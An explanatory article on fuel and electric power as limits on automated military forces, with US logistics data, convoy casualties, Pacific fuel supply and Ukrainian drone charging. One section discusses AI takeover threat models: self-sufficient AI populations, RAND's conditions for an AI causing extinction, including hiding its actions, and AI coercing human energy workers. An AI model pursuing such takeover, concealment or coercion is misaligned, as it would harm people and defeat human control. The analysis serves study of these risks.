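# Fuel and electric power as a constraint on automated military forces

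## Why energy might be the hardest supply to automate

An automated force is a military force whose vehicles, weapons and supply services run with few or no people. It may include aerial drones, robotic ground vehicles, uncrewed boats and the computers that direct them. Nearly all the energy these machines use reaches them as refined liquid fuel, mostly diesel and jet fuel, or as electricity from a battery. Operational energy is the military term for the energy used to train, move and sustain forces and weapons. Armed forces count it separately from the energy that runs permanent bases.

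A machine without a pilot or driver still needs supplies. A drone may take off, navigate and land using only software, but a person probably charged its battery from a generator that another person filled with diesel from a refinery with several hundred workers. Military planners have reason to ask how far software and robots could take over those jobs, because they would like fewer people on supply routes that an enemy can attack. Researchers who study whether AI systems could seize power and keep it also have reason to ask, because they want to know whether such systems could do without human labour entirely, and energy is an obvious supply to examine.

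### From the oil well and the power plant to the machine

Diesel starts as crude oil. Drilling crews sink the wells, and field workers drive from well to well to check pumps and fix leaks. Pipelines or ships carry the crude to a refinery, where a furnace heats it and a tall column separates it by boiling point. Other units crack heavy molecules into lighter ones and strip out sulphur. Automatic control loops hold the temperatures and pressures steady, but people still watch the control screens, walk the plant to look and listen for trouble, draw samples, and start units up or shut them down. Every few years, large crews of contractors open the equipment to clean and repair it, a weeks-long job called a turnaround.

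The fuel goes from the refinery to a depot by pipeline, train or ship, and workers there test it for water and dirt. A driver fills a tanker truck, drives it forward and connects the hose at the other end. The last step, putting a nozzle in a vehicle's tank, takes a few minutes and usually has to be done by hand.

The electrical chain starts at a power plant, where steam, hot gas, water or wind turns a generator, or solar panels make current with no moving parts. Operators run the plant, and mechanics and electricians maintain it. Transformers raise the voltage for long-distance lines, and substations lower it again near the user. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls do most of the fine balancing, while dispatchers decide which plants run and how to route power around a fault. Line crews replace the poles, insulators and cables that storms or missiles bring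 down.

A military base usually takes its power from the grid and keeps diesel generators for outages, and its electricians maintain both. A charger converts the alternating current to direct current and controls the voltage supplied to the battery cells. Someone plugs in the batteries, sets aside any that have swollen or cracked, and carries the good ones to the machines.

There is often no grid near the fighting, so units generate electricity on the spot (forward power generation), mostly by burning diesel. A battery-powered drone can therefore depend on the same tanker truck as a tank. Solar panels are the common way to produce electricity without fuel, but someone still has to carry them forward, wire them and keep them clean.

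Both chains are most automated where the equipment is stationary and conditions hardly vary. Workers are concentrated where energy passes from one carrier to the next and where equipment breaks down. A plant that needs nobody on an ordinary day may need two thousand people during a maintenance turnaround.

Weight largely determines whether a machine runs on fuel or batteries. Burning a kilogram of diesel releases about 12 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, one kWh being the energy a one-kilowatt load uses in an hour. A kilogram of lithium-ion battery pack stores about 0.2 kWh, or about one-sixtieth as much. The gap in useful work is smaller because engines waste most of the fuel's energy. If a diesel engine turns 35 percent of the heat into motion, and an electric drive 90 percent of the battery's charge, a kilogram of diesel yields about 4.2 kWh of useful work, still 23 times the 0.18 kWh from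 a kilogram of battery. An armoured vehicle that carries a tonne of diesel would need more than 20 tonnes of batteries to do the same work, which is why heavy vehicles, ships and long-range aircraft burn fuel.

The comparison understates the usefulness of batteries a little, since a battery can be recharged hundreds of times while diesel can be burned only once. Small machines also need very little energy. A litre of diesel in a small generator makes perhaps 2.5 to 3 kWh of electricity, enough to charge about 25 small quadcopter batteries of roughly 0.1 kWh each.

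### When energy is the binding constraint

A binding constraint is the one input whose shortage limits output, so that more of any other input does not help. Take a team with 40 quadcopters, each able to fly two sorties an hour, and one generator with an output of 2 kilowatts. Suppose each sortie drains one 0.1 kWh battery, and ignore charging losses. The number of sorties per hour is then

min(40 × 2, 2 ÷ 0.1) = min(80, 20) = 20.

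With one generator, the team can fly 20 sorties, and forty more drones would not raise that number. A second generator would double it. Four generators would allow 80 sorties, but a fifth would add none because the team would not have enough drones to fly more.

Energy is the hardest supply to automate only if it still runs short after the force has automated everything else as far as it can. Being essential is not enough, since a force also stops without ammunition, tyres or bearings for its motors. An energy shortage can also result from a labour shortage. A team might be short of charged batteries, for example, because it had no driver to bring fuel to the generator.

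A shortage of electric power could limit civilian AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the bank Goldman Sachs projected American data centres would fall 45 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028. The bank also projected a need for 72 gigawatts of new capacity through 2030, about the output of 72 large nuclear plants. If that is roughly right, data centres would reach a point where they had no power for more chips. An automated force that does its planning in large data centres would face the same limit.

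There is a decent case against this view, because electricity can come from many places and sources, whereas advanced chips come from very few. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, an essay on using the grid to help govern AI, acknowledges this early on but focuses on an exception, sites that draw hundreds of megawatts. Such a site needs land, cooling, transformers and usually a grid connection, and its owner cannot easily hide or move it. An automated force could therefore run its small mobile machines on scattered generators and panels, but not its heaviest computing, at least with hardware like today's.

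### Why people who study AI takeover ask about power plants

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human societies and people cannot regain it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AI systems at the time could not bring this about, though Axios also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Dependence on power plants might hold back a takeover even after the software had become good enough to attempt one.

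Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, based a milestone for forecasters on that dependence. In her January post *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), she asked when there would be a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. The population would qualify if its AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

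Being able to run power plants would not by itself make AI systems self-sufficient. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagined a world where AI systems could run the plants through robots, but people still built and maintained them. If those people all died at once, she wrote, the systems might struggle to make and deploy enough robots to keep the grid up, though they might find some creative solution. Just to avoid powering down, they would have to repair and eventually replace the physical equipment they run on. To grow, they would also have to mine, make chips and build new sources of power. She thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

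In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds of automation, which apply to any sector of the economy. She defined them in words, but they are easy to express in symbols. Let Y(H, A) be a sector's output with human workers H and AI systems A, with its ordinary machinery still in place.

- Adequacy is the first point at which output without people is above zero: Y(0, A) > 0.
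- Parity comes when removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing all the people would: Y(0, A) > Y(H, 0).
- Supremacy comes when output would rise if the people left: Y(0, A) > Y(H, A).

She used farming to illustrate how far a sector can mechanise without reaching even the first of these. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without tractors and harvesters, but they would fall by 100 percent if there were no farmers to operate the machines. Refineries and power grids are similar at present, in that they are full of automatic controls but would sooner or later stop with nobody present.

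Cotra includes power plants in "AI production", along with chips, chip factories and the firms that equip those factories. She expects AI research to pass the thresholds before AI production does. She wrote that by the time AI production reaches supremacy, every country would rely wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

Adequacy is a low standard for a force at war. A power sector operating at 2 percent of its former output would meet it, but an army that relied on that sector might still lose, particularly if an enemy were attacking the substations. The force would need enough output to fight and repairs that kept up with the damage. Cotra's definition, which she wrote for a world with no opponents left, includes neither requirement.

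The research organisation RAND reached the same dependence from another direction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in May 2025, Vermeer listed four things that an AI would need:

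1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the key physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one of the four were missing. The fourth involves energy. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quoted the passage of RAND's report on a pathogen spread by drones. The researchers wrote that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", and an AI would still have to reach isolated communities.

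Critics of the RAND study argue that it set the wrong threshold, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory. They show enough strength that the rest give up. The Netherlands, a country of some nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one person in 8,000. An AI that gained control in that way could hire or deceive people while it took its time over anything else it meant to do. The critics' argument seems right about control. It also changes the role of energy, because an AI would need to run without human maintainers to survive human extinction, but not to rule over people who still go to work at the power station.

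An AI that ruled in that way would still depend on electricity, however, and a second line of argument in the takeover debate starts from this weakness. An AI that runs in data centres cannot function through a long blackout, which people can survive, though miserably. As long as it cannot replace the people who supply its electricity, they can cut it off, and so can anyone able to bomb or sabotage a few large sites. It could try to build its own robot industry, but ordinary factories and power stations are conspicuous, and its opponents might strike before it finished.

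AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, makes a similar argument about knowledge. People run the power plants and make the many spare parts that a grid uses up. An AI that planned to outlive them would have to be sure it could do all of this, and the only way to be sure is to practise, which people could notice far more easily than a hidden intention. The argument is persuasive as long as the practice looks unusual, but it is much weaker if companies openly hand the running of plants to AI systems, one job at a time, to save money.

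### How many people the machines would still need

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation for the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI* and has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Cotra still thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

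Much of the gap comes from different views about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots do little useful work mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee puts more weight on the hardware. Robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a person who can work for thirty years. He gave the example of a small delivery robot he had watched on a university campus six years earlier. It worked fine and needed no breakthrough, but such robots are still not everywhere, probably because of repairs, human help and thin margins.

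Even if robots suddenly became much more capable, they would still have to be built. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, starts from that case, in which demand for capable robots might be nearly unlimited but the pace of production would depend on how fast firms could build factories and obtain components.

Cotra then proposed an easier milestone, in which millions of robots do most of the physical work but the AI population still needs some human labor. She suggested that it might need only thousands of people, perhaps unskilled workers wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee agreed that this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. When pressed, he was less sure, and said it might be millions or hundreds of millions.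 He reasoned that robots might do 99 percent of a job and still leave 1 percent for a person, who would have to be on site, at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole.

Both of them guess that the number today is in the tens of millions, so their disagreement is about how fast it will fall. If ten million people keep an energy system running and machines take over 99 percent of their work, 100,000 people are still needed. Getting down to a thousand requires automating 99.99 percent of the work. Lee's point about location also fits some parts of the energy supply better than others. A refinery's odd jobs are all on one site, where a resident crew could handle them, while a power grid's are spread along thousands of kilometres of line.

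Neither debater had data on this, as Cotra acknowledged. She wanted somebody to map the whole system that sustains AI, including how automated each step of power production is, and to track how many people it could lose without affecting the AI systems. The number matters to her because it affects how much force would be needed to control the remaining workers. Controlling ten million workers takes something like a state, but if the system needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people would be enough.

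The most serious objection to treating energy as a barrier is that an AI could hold power while people kept running the plants. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra accepted that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Workers would not have to approve of whoever was in charge to keep working, since they need their wages and their families use the same electricity. AI Impacts answers that an AI would need the cooperation of everyone in the world with the relevant skills, which is much harder to get than the cooperation of a small group it chose itself.

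Forced labour seems able to keep energy flowing for a while, but it is probably less reliable when the work is skilled, the workers can leave and a war is going on around them. Ukrainian staff kept working at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant after Russian troops seized it in March 2022, but many of them left, and by that September the plant had stopped supplying the grid. A human government with an automated army would face the same problem, since it could still need the consent of its refinery workers even if it no longer needed that of soldiers.

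### Five questions about any energy supply

Automating the energy supply involves several problems that a force might solve at very different times. Five questions distinguish them, and the answers can differ sharply for the same fuel convoy, refinery or reactor.

1. How much energy does the force need, and in what form? A few kilowatt-hours for a drone team and the fuel for an armoured division are different problems.
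2. How does the energy reach the machine? This covers the pipeline, the truck and the cable, and also the final metre, where someone holds a nozzle or swaps a battery.
3. Who operates the plants that make it? Software already does much of this work in steady conditions, which leaves start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies.
4. Who repairs them? Lasting a few weeks without people and lasting indefinitely are different tests, because a full tank or a sound turbine can pass the first, and only a supply of skilled labour and spare parts can pass the second.
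5. How fast can the supply grow? A force that expands needs new plants as well as working ones, and energy is the slowest sector to reproduce in one model of a self-building robot economy, though some people expect such an economy to run out of chips long before it runs out of solar panels.

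## How the United States fuels its forces in the field

The American armed forces burn more fuel than any other military, and they publish enough data to show how much a force of jets, ships and armoured vehicles needs. They used over 73 million barrels on operations and training in fiscal 2022, according to the Pentagon's public page *Operational Energy*, which still gave that total after the Pentagon took the name Department of War in 2025. Bennett and Owens (2019), in a publication also titled *Operational Energy*, put the 2017 figure at over 85 million barrels, which cost about $8 billion. The Air Force used the most, followed by the Navy and then the Army.

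Fiscal 2022, the first full year after American troops left Afghanistan, was quiet by recent standards. The total for 2026 is probably higher because the United States has since fought a war with Iran.

### How many refineries that takes

Seventy-three million barrels a year is 200,000 barrels a day. A barrel holds 42 US gallons (159 litres) and releases roughly 1.6 megawatt-hours of heat when burned as jet fuel, so the daily total is about 320,000 megawatt-hours, an average of 13 gigawatts. Engines that turn 35 percent of that heat into motion would produce between 4 and 5 gigawatts of mechanical power, roughly the output of four or five large nuclear plants.

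This is not much by the standards of the oil industry. *U.S. refining capacity decreased during 2025* (2026), published by the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, listed 130 operable refineries in January 2026 with a combined capacity of 18.2 million barrels a day. The military's average use equals 1.1 percent of that capacity. The largest refinery, at Port Arthur in Texas, can process 656,000 barrels a day, more than three times what the armed forces use.

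That comparison makes the job look a little too easy. Refinery capacity measures the crude oil going in, whereas the military buys particular products coming out. American refineries turn roughly 40 percent of their crude into diesel and jet fuel, and most of the rest into petrol and other products that tanks and jets can't use. To supply 200,000 barrels of usable fuel, a force would have to process

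200,000 ÷ 0.4 = 500,000 barrels of crude a day.

That is about three-quarters of Port Arthur, or three to four refineries of average American size.

A large war would need far more fuel. *Appendix H* of a study of a war over Taiwan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, assumes a demand of 900,000 barrels of jet fuel a day, four and a half times the 2022 average for all fuels. Jet fuel is usually only about a tenth of what an American refinery makes, so this would be half the country's jet fuel output. Refiners could make more jet fuel by diverting some of what they now sell as diesel. If they could divert all of it, which is optimistic, sixteen average refineries could meet the demand.

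So an automated force on the American scale would have to run a handful of refineries in peacetime and perhaps several dozen in a Pacific war. Either number is small enough that a government could concentrate its engineers and robots on those plants, and that an enemy could list them all as targets.

### From the seller to a forward base

In 2022, 48 percent of the fuel came from sellers outside the United States. This avoids shipping it across an ocean, but trucks still have to carry it the last few hundred miles. *Sustain the Mission Project* (Eady, Siegel and colleagues, 2009), a study for the Army Environmental Policy Institute, describes a standard journey from Kuwait to a Stryker brigade in Iraq. The brigade had 3,972 soldiers, fought from eight-wheeled armoured vehicles and used about 6,850 gallons of fuel a day.

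| Leg | Round trip (miles) | Load per truck (gallons) | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuwait to Cedar II, a base in southern Iraq | 450 | 8,000 | Contractors |
| Cedar II to the regional supply command | 500 | 5,000 | Half contractors, half soldiers |
| Supply command to the brigade's support battalion | 100 | 5,000 | Half contractors, half soldiers |
| Support battalion to the unit | 50 | 2,500 | Soldiers |

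A convoy had sixteen fuel trucks, each with a gunman, and four gun trucks with four soldiers each. Two Apache attack helicopters flew overhead for 20 to 40 percent of the way. Assuming each fuel truck also had one driver, the convoy had 48 people on the ground, only sixteen of whom drove fuel trucks.

The brigade shared these convoys with other units. At the study's average speed of 35 miles an hour, the brigade's share comes to about 230 person-hours on the road for each delivery of 13,700 gallons, a two-day supply, or about one minute per gallon. Another 92 soldiers, one for every 43 they supplied, handled the brigade's fuel at its own supply company and at a larger logistics unit behind it.

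Delivery also used fuel. The brigade's share of each run was about 3,400 vehicle-miles and a little over three hours of Apache flying. If the vehicles averaged 5 miles to the gallon and an Apache burned 150 gallons an hour, the delivery used about 1,200 gallons, or 8 to 9 percent of the fuel it brought, and driverless vehicles would use about as much.

Driverless trucks also wouldn't remove most of the people, since two-thirds of those in the convoy were guards. Some of the guards were there to protect the drivers and would no longer be needed for that. But attackers would still want to steal or burn the fuel, and robot tankers with no escort would be an easy target for anyone with a rifle. An army could accept some losses, or replace the guards with armed machines, which would also need fuel.

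A pipeline avoids the problem over part of the route. Eady and colleagues looked at a flexible pipeline that could move 850,000 gallons a day and would replace the whole first leg from Kuwait. It needs no drivers, but people have to patrol it and repair leaks, and their estimate left out any casualties among its guards.

Planning has been easier to automate than driving. In 2017 the Pentagon's innovation unit and Google helped Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, build software called Jigsaw for scheduling aerial refuelling. Bennett and Owens wrote that it halved planning time and saved three or four aircraft crews a day and about 51,000 gallons of fuel a week. Central Command was then distributing 3.5 million gallons a day, so the software saved about 0.2 percent of that fuel.

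The brigade itself used 1.7 gallons per soldier per day, while all the fuel the Army bought for Iraq in fiscal 2007 works out at about 9 gallons a day for each of the 150,000 soldiers there. Helicopters, supply trucks, large bases and other units burned the difference. A Washington think tank gave a much higher figure of 27.3 gallons per soldier per day for April 2008 (CNAS 2009). But its monthly total of 1.2 million barrels would be only about 11 gallons a day for each of 150,000 soldiers, so the higher figure probably counts something else or is wrong.

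### Casualties on the fuel convoys

On 9 April 2004 a convoy with 17 fuel trucks left the American base at Balad for Baghdad and drove into an ambush. Two soldiers and five contractors died, and four more Americans went missing, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. Attacks like this led the Army to ask how many people it was losing relative to the fuel it delivered.

Eady and colleagues started from the Army's records of people, including civilians, killed or wounded on resupply convoys. In fiscal 2007 there were 263 casualties in Iraq and 75 in Afghanistan. Nobody had recorded what each convoy carried, so they used an Army estimate that fuel made up half of the average load by volume, and attributed half of the casualties to fuel.

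Nobody had recorded the number of convoys either. They estimated it by dividing the fuel bought for each country by the capacity of a full sixteen-truck convoy, 97,818 gallons. For Iraq this gave

502,110,368 ÷ 97,818 = 5,133 convoys, and 132 ÷ 5,133 = 0.026 casualties per convoy,

or one casualty for every 38.5 fuel convoys. For Afghanistan, 38 casualties over 897 convoys came to one in 24.

These numbers are rough, partly because splitting casualties by volume assumes that a fuel truck is no more dangerous than a truck full of bottled water, which seems unlikely. The Afghan figure also relies on Iraqi convoy sizes, because the Army had no scenario for Afghanistan. If convoys there were smaller, there were more of them, and the risk on each was lower. Katherine Hammack, an assistant secretary of the Army, later said that one convoy in 46 in Afghanistan suffered a casualty, a lower rate (*Army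 Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical*, 2013). She was counting convoys with casualties rather than casualties per convoy, so a convoy in which a bomb hurt several people counted only once.

A bigger problem is that the study counts convoys inconsistently when it estimates casualties prevented. The figure of 97,818 gallons is the average convoy load over all four legs, weighted by distance, so each of the 5,133 convoys represents the whole journey. But in estimating the effect of a cut in fuel use, Eady and colleagues applied the same casualty rate per convoy to each leg separately. This meant they counted 136 convoys for a brigade's annual fuel instead of 24. They concluded that twenty brigades using a fifth less fuel would avoid 70 casualties in five years. Counting convoys the same way throughout gives about 12.

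The Army's records show 3,046 casualties on all resupply convoys between 2003 and 2007, including some civilians. By the study's breakdown, fuel and water convoys would account for about 2,100 of them. A more widely cited estimate, which Task & Purpose attributed to NATO by way of RAND, is that attacks on fuel and water convoys killed or wounded 3,000 American troops in those years. This appears to be the Army's total, mistakenly described as covering only American troops and only fuel and water convoys.

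Still, the convoys were dangerous. Resupply accounted for 10 to 12 percent of all Army casualties in the two wars, and the best argument for uncrewed trucks is that they could reduce those casualties. But these figures are not evidence that the attacks stopped the fuel from getting through, or that a robot convoy would lose fewer trucks.

### What delivery adds to the price

The Pentagon paid an average of about $2.24 a gallon for fuel in 2017. The "fully burdened" cost also includes the cost of delivering the fuel to the user. The Army Environmental Policy Institute's *SMP2 Final Technical Report* developed a method and a planning tool for estimating this cost, which include equipment, personnel and transport to and within the war zone as well as the fuel.

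The cost of supplying fuel to U.S. forces in the field depends mostly on where they are. In 2009, Pentagon officials gave a figure of up to $400 a gallon for the most remote posts in Afghanistan, where helicopters sometimes carried the fuel in. That was an extreme case; fuel trucked along a safe road costs a few dollars a gallon more than at the depot. A year earlier, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that deployed systems consumed about three-quarters of the department's energy but that nobody was in charge of monitoring them, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

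Automating a force would save wages, but the military would still pay for trucks, escorts and the fuel they burn. Such delivery costs make up most of the cost of supplying fuel to a post that only a helicopter can reach.

### What changes when the crew is gone

Robots need no food or water, but they need more electricity. *Sustainable Mobile Electrical Infrastructure* (Bergsrud, Zellner and Scott, 2019), a proposal from a US Navy research centre, uses this trade-off as part of its case for charging robots wirelessly. It does not quantify the trade-off, but the Army's figures for the Stryker brigade allow a rough estimate.

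At 8 litres per soldier, the brigade drank about 8,400 gallons of water a day, more than the 6,850 gallons of fuel it burned. Eady and colleagues estimated that Iraq had 3,287 water convoys and 5,133 fuel convoys in fiscal 2007, so a force that needed no drinking water would have required 39 percent fewer fuel and water convoys. It also would not have needed the bottling plant, for which the Army supplied two 2-megawatt diesel generators, seven new wells and seven military police. Nor would it have needed food, of which Central Command was serving 250,000 meals a day in 2019.

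The fuel saving is harder to estimate. In the Army study, the brigade's generators burned 38,189 gallons a year, only 1.6 percent of its fuel. That seems low, since it would run 609 kilowatts of generators at an average output of only about 44 kilowatts. The Defense Science Board estimated in 2008 that generators would burn about a third of the Army's fuel in wartime. The two figures differ in scope, because a brigade's own generators don't power the large bases behind it, where thousands of people sleep in air-conditioned tents and containers. A reasonable guess is that removing people would save very little fuel in a fighting unit and a good deal at a large base.

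Central Command began replacing diesel-powered floodlights with about 2,000 solar ones in 2016 and saved 13 million gallons of fuel in roughly three years. Robots with infrared cameras might not need floodlights at all. Bennett and Owens put the combined annual saving from the solar lights, the Jigsaw software and a machine that turns cooking oil into fuel at 6.3 million gallons. That is 1,260 truckloads, but less than two days of the command's fuel distribution.

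Computing would use up some of the saving. Suppose each of the brigade's 300 or so Strykers carried sensors and a computer that drew 500 watts around the clock. Then

300 × 0.5 kW × 24 hours = 3,600 kWh a day.

At about 10 kWh per gallon, that is 360 gallons, or 5 percent of the brigade's fuel, and more than three times what the brigade's generators burn in the Army study. The estimate is crude. A machine can power down while it waits, whereas a crew in a hot vehicle needs the engine running to stay cool. Charging small drones would add to the load, though each one needs little power.

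Most of the fuel goes into moving heavy things, and a driver adds almost nothing to the weight. An M1 Abrams tank weighs more than sixty tonnes and burns about two gallons a mile. Its four crew members and their equipment weigh less than half a tonne. Removing the crew saves much fuel only if designers also remove the armour and space the crew needed, making the vehicle much lighter.

An aircraft's fuel use depends heavily on its design. The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven drone, carries about 600 gallons and can stay up for around 27 hours, so it burns about 22 gallons an hour. The larger RQ-4 Global Hawk, a jet drone with the wingspan of an airliner, burns about 75 gallons an hour, and a piloted F-16 fighter burns several hundred. The drones use less fuel because they are slow and have long, thin wings. An uncrewed aircraft that had to fly like an F-16 with the same load would need nearly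 as much fuel.

Automated forces would also still need fuel for transport. In the early 2010s the Air Force bought about 2.5 billion gallons of fuel a year, and Air Mobility Command, which flies its cargo aircraft and many of its tankers, used 37 percent of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Efficiently Delivering Worldwide*. Some of those flights carried troops, but the rest carried ammunition, spare parts and fuel, all of which automated forces would still need.

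### Fuel across the Pacific

American planners now worry more about long-range missiles than about roadside bombs. The Department of War warns that Chinese and Russian weapons and cyberattacks could degrade its ability to supply its forces with energy. The department wants to cut demand and find other energy sources, but it expects to keep relying on liquid fuel in the near to medium term.

Even the war with Iran, a much weaker opponent, drew on fuel stocks from other regions. General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, told DefenseScoop (2026) in April that Central Command was getting help from the Pacific command, "primarily from fuel". The navy performed well in that war, but two retired captains, Collins and Eyer, cautioned in July in *Performance Is Not Endurance* that this did not show how it would manage in a long war against an equal.

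In the Pacific, the distances are longer and there are fewer places to store fuel. In 2022 the Pentagon decided to close Red Hill, an underground depot in Hawaii that had leaked into the local drinking water. The depot could hold about 250 million gallons, enough for 30 days of the military's average worldwide use, but less than a week at the rate the Heritage Foundation assumes for a war over Taiwan. Spreading the fuel among smaller depots makes it harder to destroy in one strike. But it also requires more frequent trips by ship, which adds risk, as Congressman Mike Gallagher pointed out in a letter reported by the Taipei Times (2024).

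The Heritage Foundation estimates that the war would need 900,000 barrels a day, and that routes under American control could deliver at most 300,000 to 400,000, and only with a continuous stream of tankers. Some of the islands that the Air Force hopes to use, such as Wake, have no fuel infrastructure. The foundation campaigns for higher defence spending, and its demand figure might well be too high, but even half that figure would exceed what the routes could deliver.

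Refineries on the U.S. West Coast are also closing. Two, with a combined capacity of about 284,000 barrels a day, had stopped refining by March 2026, and the EIA notes that few pipelines bring fuel to the region from the Gulf Coast. Fuel from Japan or South Korea would have a shorter trip, but refineries there are within range of Chinese missiles.

*TRANSCOM to Double Sealift Tanker Force*, an article in the naval magazine *Seapower*, reported that the government had ten American-flagged tankers in a programme that guarantees their use in wartime, and planned to double the number. A tanker of this type holds roughly 330,000 barrels. If each took five weeks to load, cross from the West Coast, unload and return, ten would deliver about 94,000 barrels a day. Twenty would deliver about 190,000, still only a fifth of the Heritage estimate.

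Reed told the Senate in March 2026 that his command had finished two assessments of whether regional commands could get enough bulk fuel in wartime, and a first one with close allies. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, had told senators in April 2025 that the fleet resupplying warships and forward forces was at about 60 percent of what he needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Paparo*. He could hire commercial tankers in peacetime, but only military ships and aircraft would go forward into a battle. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he was still asking for more logistics ships a year later.

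Paparo also told the senators that 17 of his existing supply ships were laid up for lack of crew. Automation might put those ships to sea, whereas more fuel in the depots would not. He supported using small uncrewed craft to supply scattered units, but these would meet little of the fuel demand in a war that used almost three tanker loads of jet fuel a day.

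## How Ukrainian drone teams charge their batteries

A Ukrainian drone team uses far less energy than an armoured brigade, but it needs that energy in a cellar or dugout within range of enemy drones. The team finds targets with small quadcopters and hits them with attack drones. Both run on lithium batteries, which the soldiers often charge from a petrol generator.

Serowik and Szulczyk (2026), in *Powering the Front*, a lessons-learned report for the US Army, described how front-line units get their electricity. They gave these figures:

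- A drone battery lasts for 25 to 35 minutes of flight and takes 60 to 90 minutes to recharge.
- A team charges 10 to 12 batteries a day and uses 2 to 3 kWh.
- A company uses 20 to 30 kWh a day.
- A team with two small generators burns 20 to 30 litres of petrol a day.

The two officers acknowledged that AI had helped to write the report, so the numbers are worth checking.

### How much energy a team needs

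The flight and charging times look about right. The United Nations course slides *Mavic 3 Enterprise* (2025) list a maximum flight time of 45 minutes without wind and a charging time of 70 minutes. The Mavic 3 is a Chinese quadcopter that weighs about a kilogram, and both the Ukrainian and Russian armies use it for reconnaissance. Wind and the need to keep some charge for the flight home would easily cut 45 minutes to 30.

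Because charging takes longer than flying, a team needs several batteries for each drone. To keep one drone in the air without a break, with flights of 30 minutes and charging times of 75 minutes, it needs

1 + 75 ÷ 30 = 3.5,

so four batteries. With 25-minute flights and 90-minute charging it needs five.

The energy figure of 2 to 3 kWh is plausible for everything a team plugs in, but too high for small quadcopters alone. A Mavic 3 battery holds 77 watt-hours, according to its maker, DJI, so twelve charges take 0.92 kWh, or about 1 kWh after losses in the charger. Reaching 2 or 3 kWh would take 200 to 250 watt-hours per charge, and some larger attack drones carry batteries of that size. The figure might also include the team's other equipment. A Starlink satellite terminal that draws 75 watts uses 1.8 kWh a day, which brings the total with twelve Mavic charges to 2.8 kWh.

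### Where the petrol goes

The petrol figure is the strangest of the four. A litre of petrol releases about 8.9 kWh of heat when it burns. Taking the middle of each range, the share that becomes useful electricity is

2.5 ÷ (25 × 8.9) = 0.011,

or about 1 percent.

The generator is not that bad. One model that Serowik and Szulczyk name is the EU2200i, which runs for 3.2 hours on a full tank at its rated output of 1.8 kilowatts, or for 8.1 hours at a quarter of that, according to Honda. Honda gives the size of the tank as 3.6 litres. The electricity from each litre is therefore

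- at full load, 3.2 × 1.8 ÷ 3.6 = 1.6 kWh, or 18 percent of the heat;
- at quarter load, 8.1 × 0.45 ÷ 3.6 = 1.0 kWh, or 11 percent.

Small petrol engines lose most of their fuel's energy as heat through the exhaust and the cylinder walls. They are even less efficient at light load, because the engine burns fuel just to overcome friction and pull air past a nearly closed throttle. Drone batteries are a light load for this generator, since three Mavic batteries charging together draw about 300 watts, a sixth of what it can supply.

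That accounts for a fall to about 10 percent, but not to 1 percent. The other factor must be running time. Two of these generators at quarter load, day and night, would burn

2 × 24 × 3.6 ÷ 8.1 = 21 litres,

which is within the reported range. But they would also produce about 22 kWh, eight or nine times what the team supposedly uses. Perhaps teams leave generators running for hours with almost nothing plugged in, or perhaps they run heaters and jammers that the 2 to 3 kWh leaves out. It is also possible that the petrol figure really belongs to a company. A company's 20 to 30 kWh would take 20 to 30 litres at quarter-load efficiency, which is a suspiciously good match.

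The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects reports from American units, found in 2025 that these units often run their generators at less than a tenth of capacity, which wastes fuel and produces unnecessary heat and noise.

The usual remedy is a portable power station, a large battery with sockets and an inverter that converts the battery's direct current to mains-type alternating current. The generator runs at high output for a short time to fill the power station, then shuts down while the station charges the drone batteries. At full output, the Honda could make 2 to 3 kWh in less than two hours from less than two litres of petrol, though charging losses would add a little to the time and fuel needed. If a team really burned 25 litres a day, this method could save more than 90 percent of it.

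According to the U.S. Army's *Best Practices on Operationalizing Battlefield Energy*, American teams ran for 56 to 96 hours on one battery module, and generators needed to run only six hours a day. Ukrainian companies make similar equipment. The director of one told Ukrinform that its Strumko station can charge six to eight drone batteries at once, and 15 to 30 in total before it needs recharging (*Ukraine develops frontline power modules designed for extreme conditions*). That would cover one or two days of flying.

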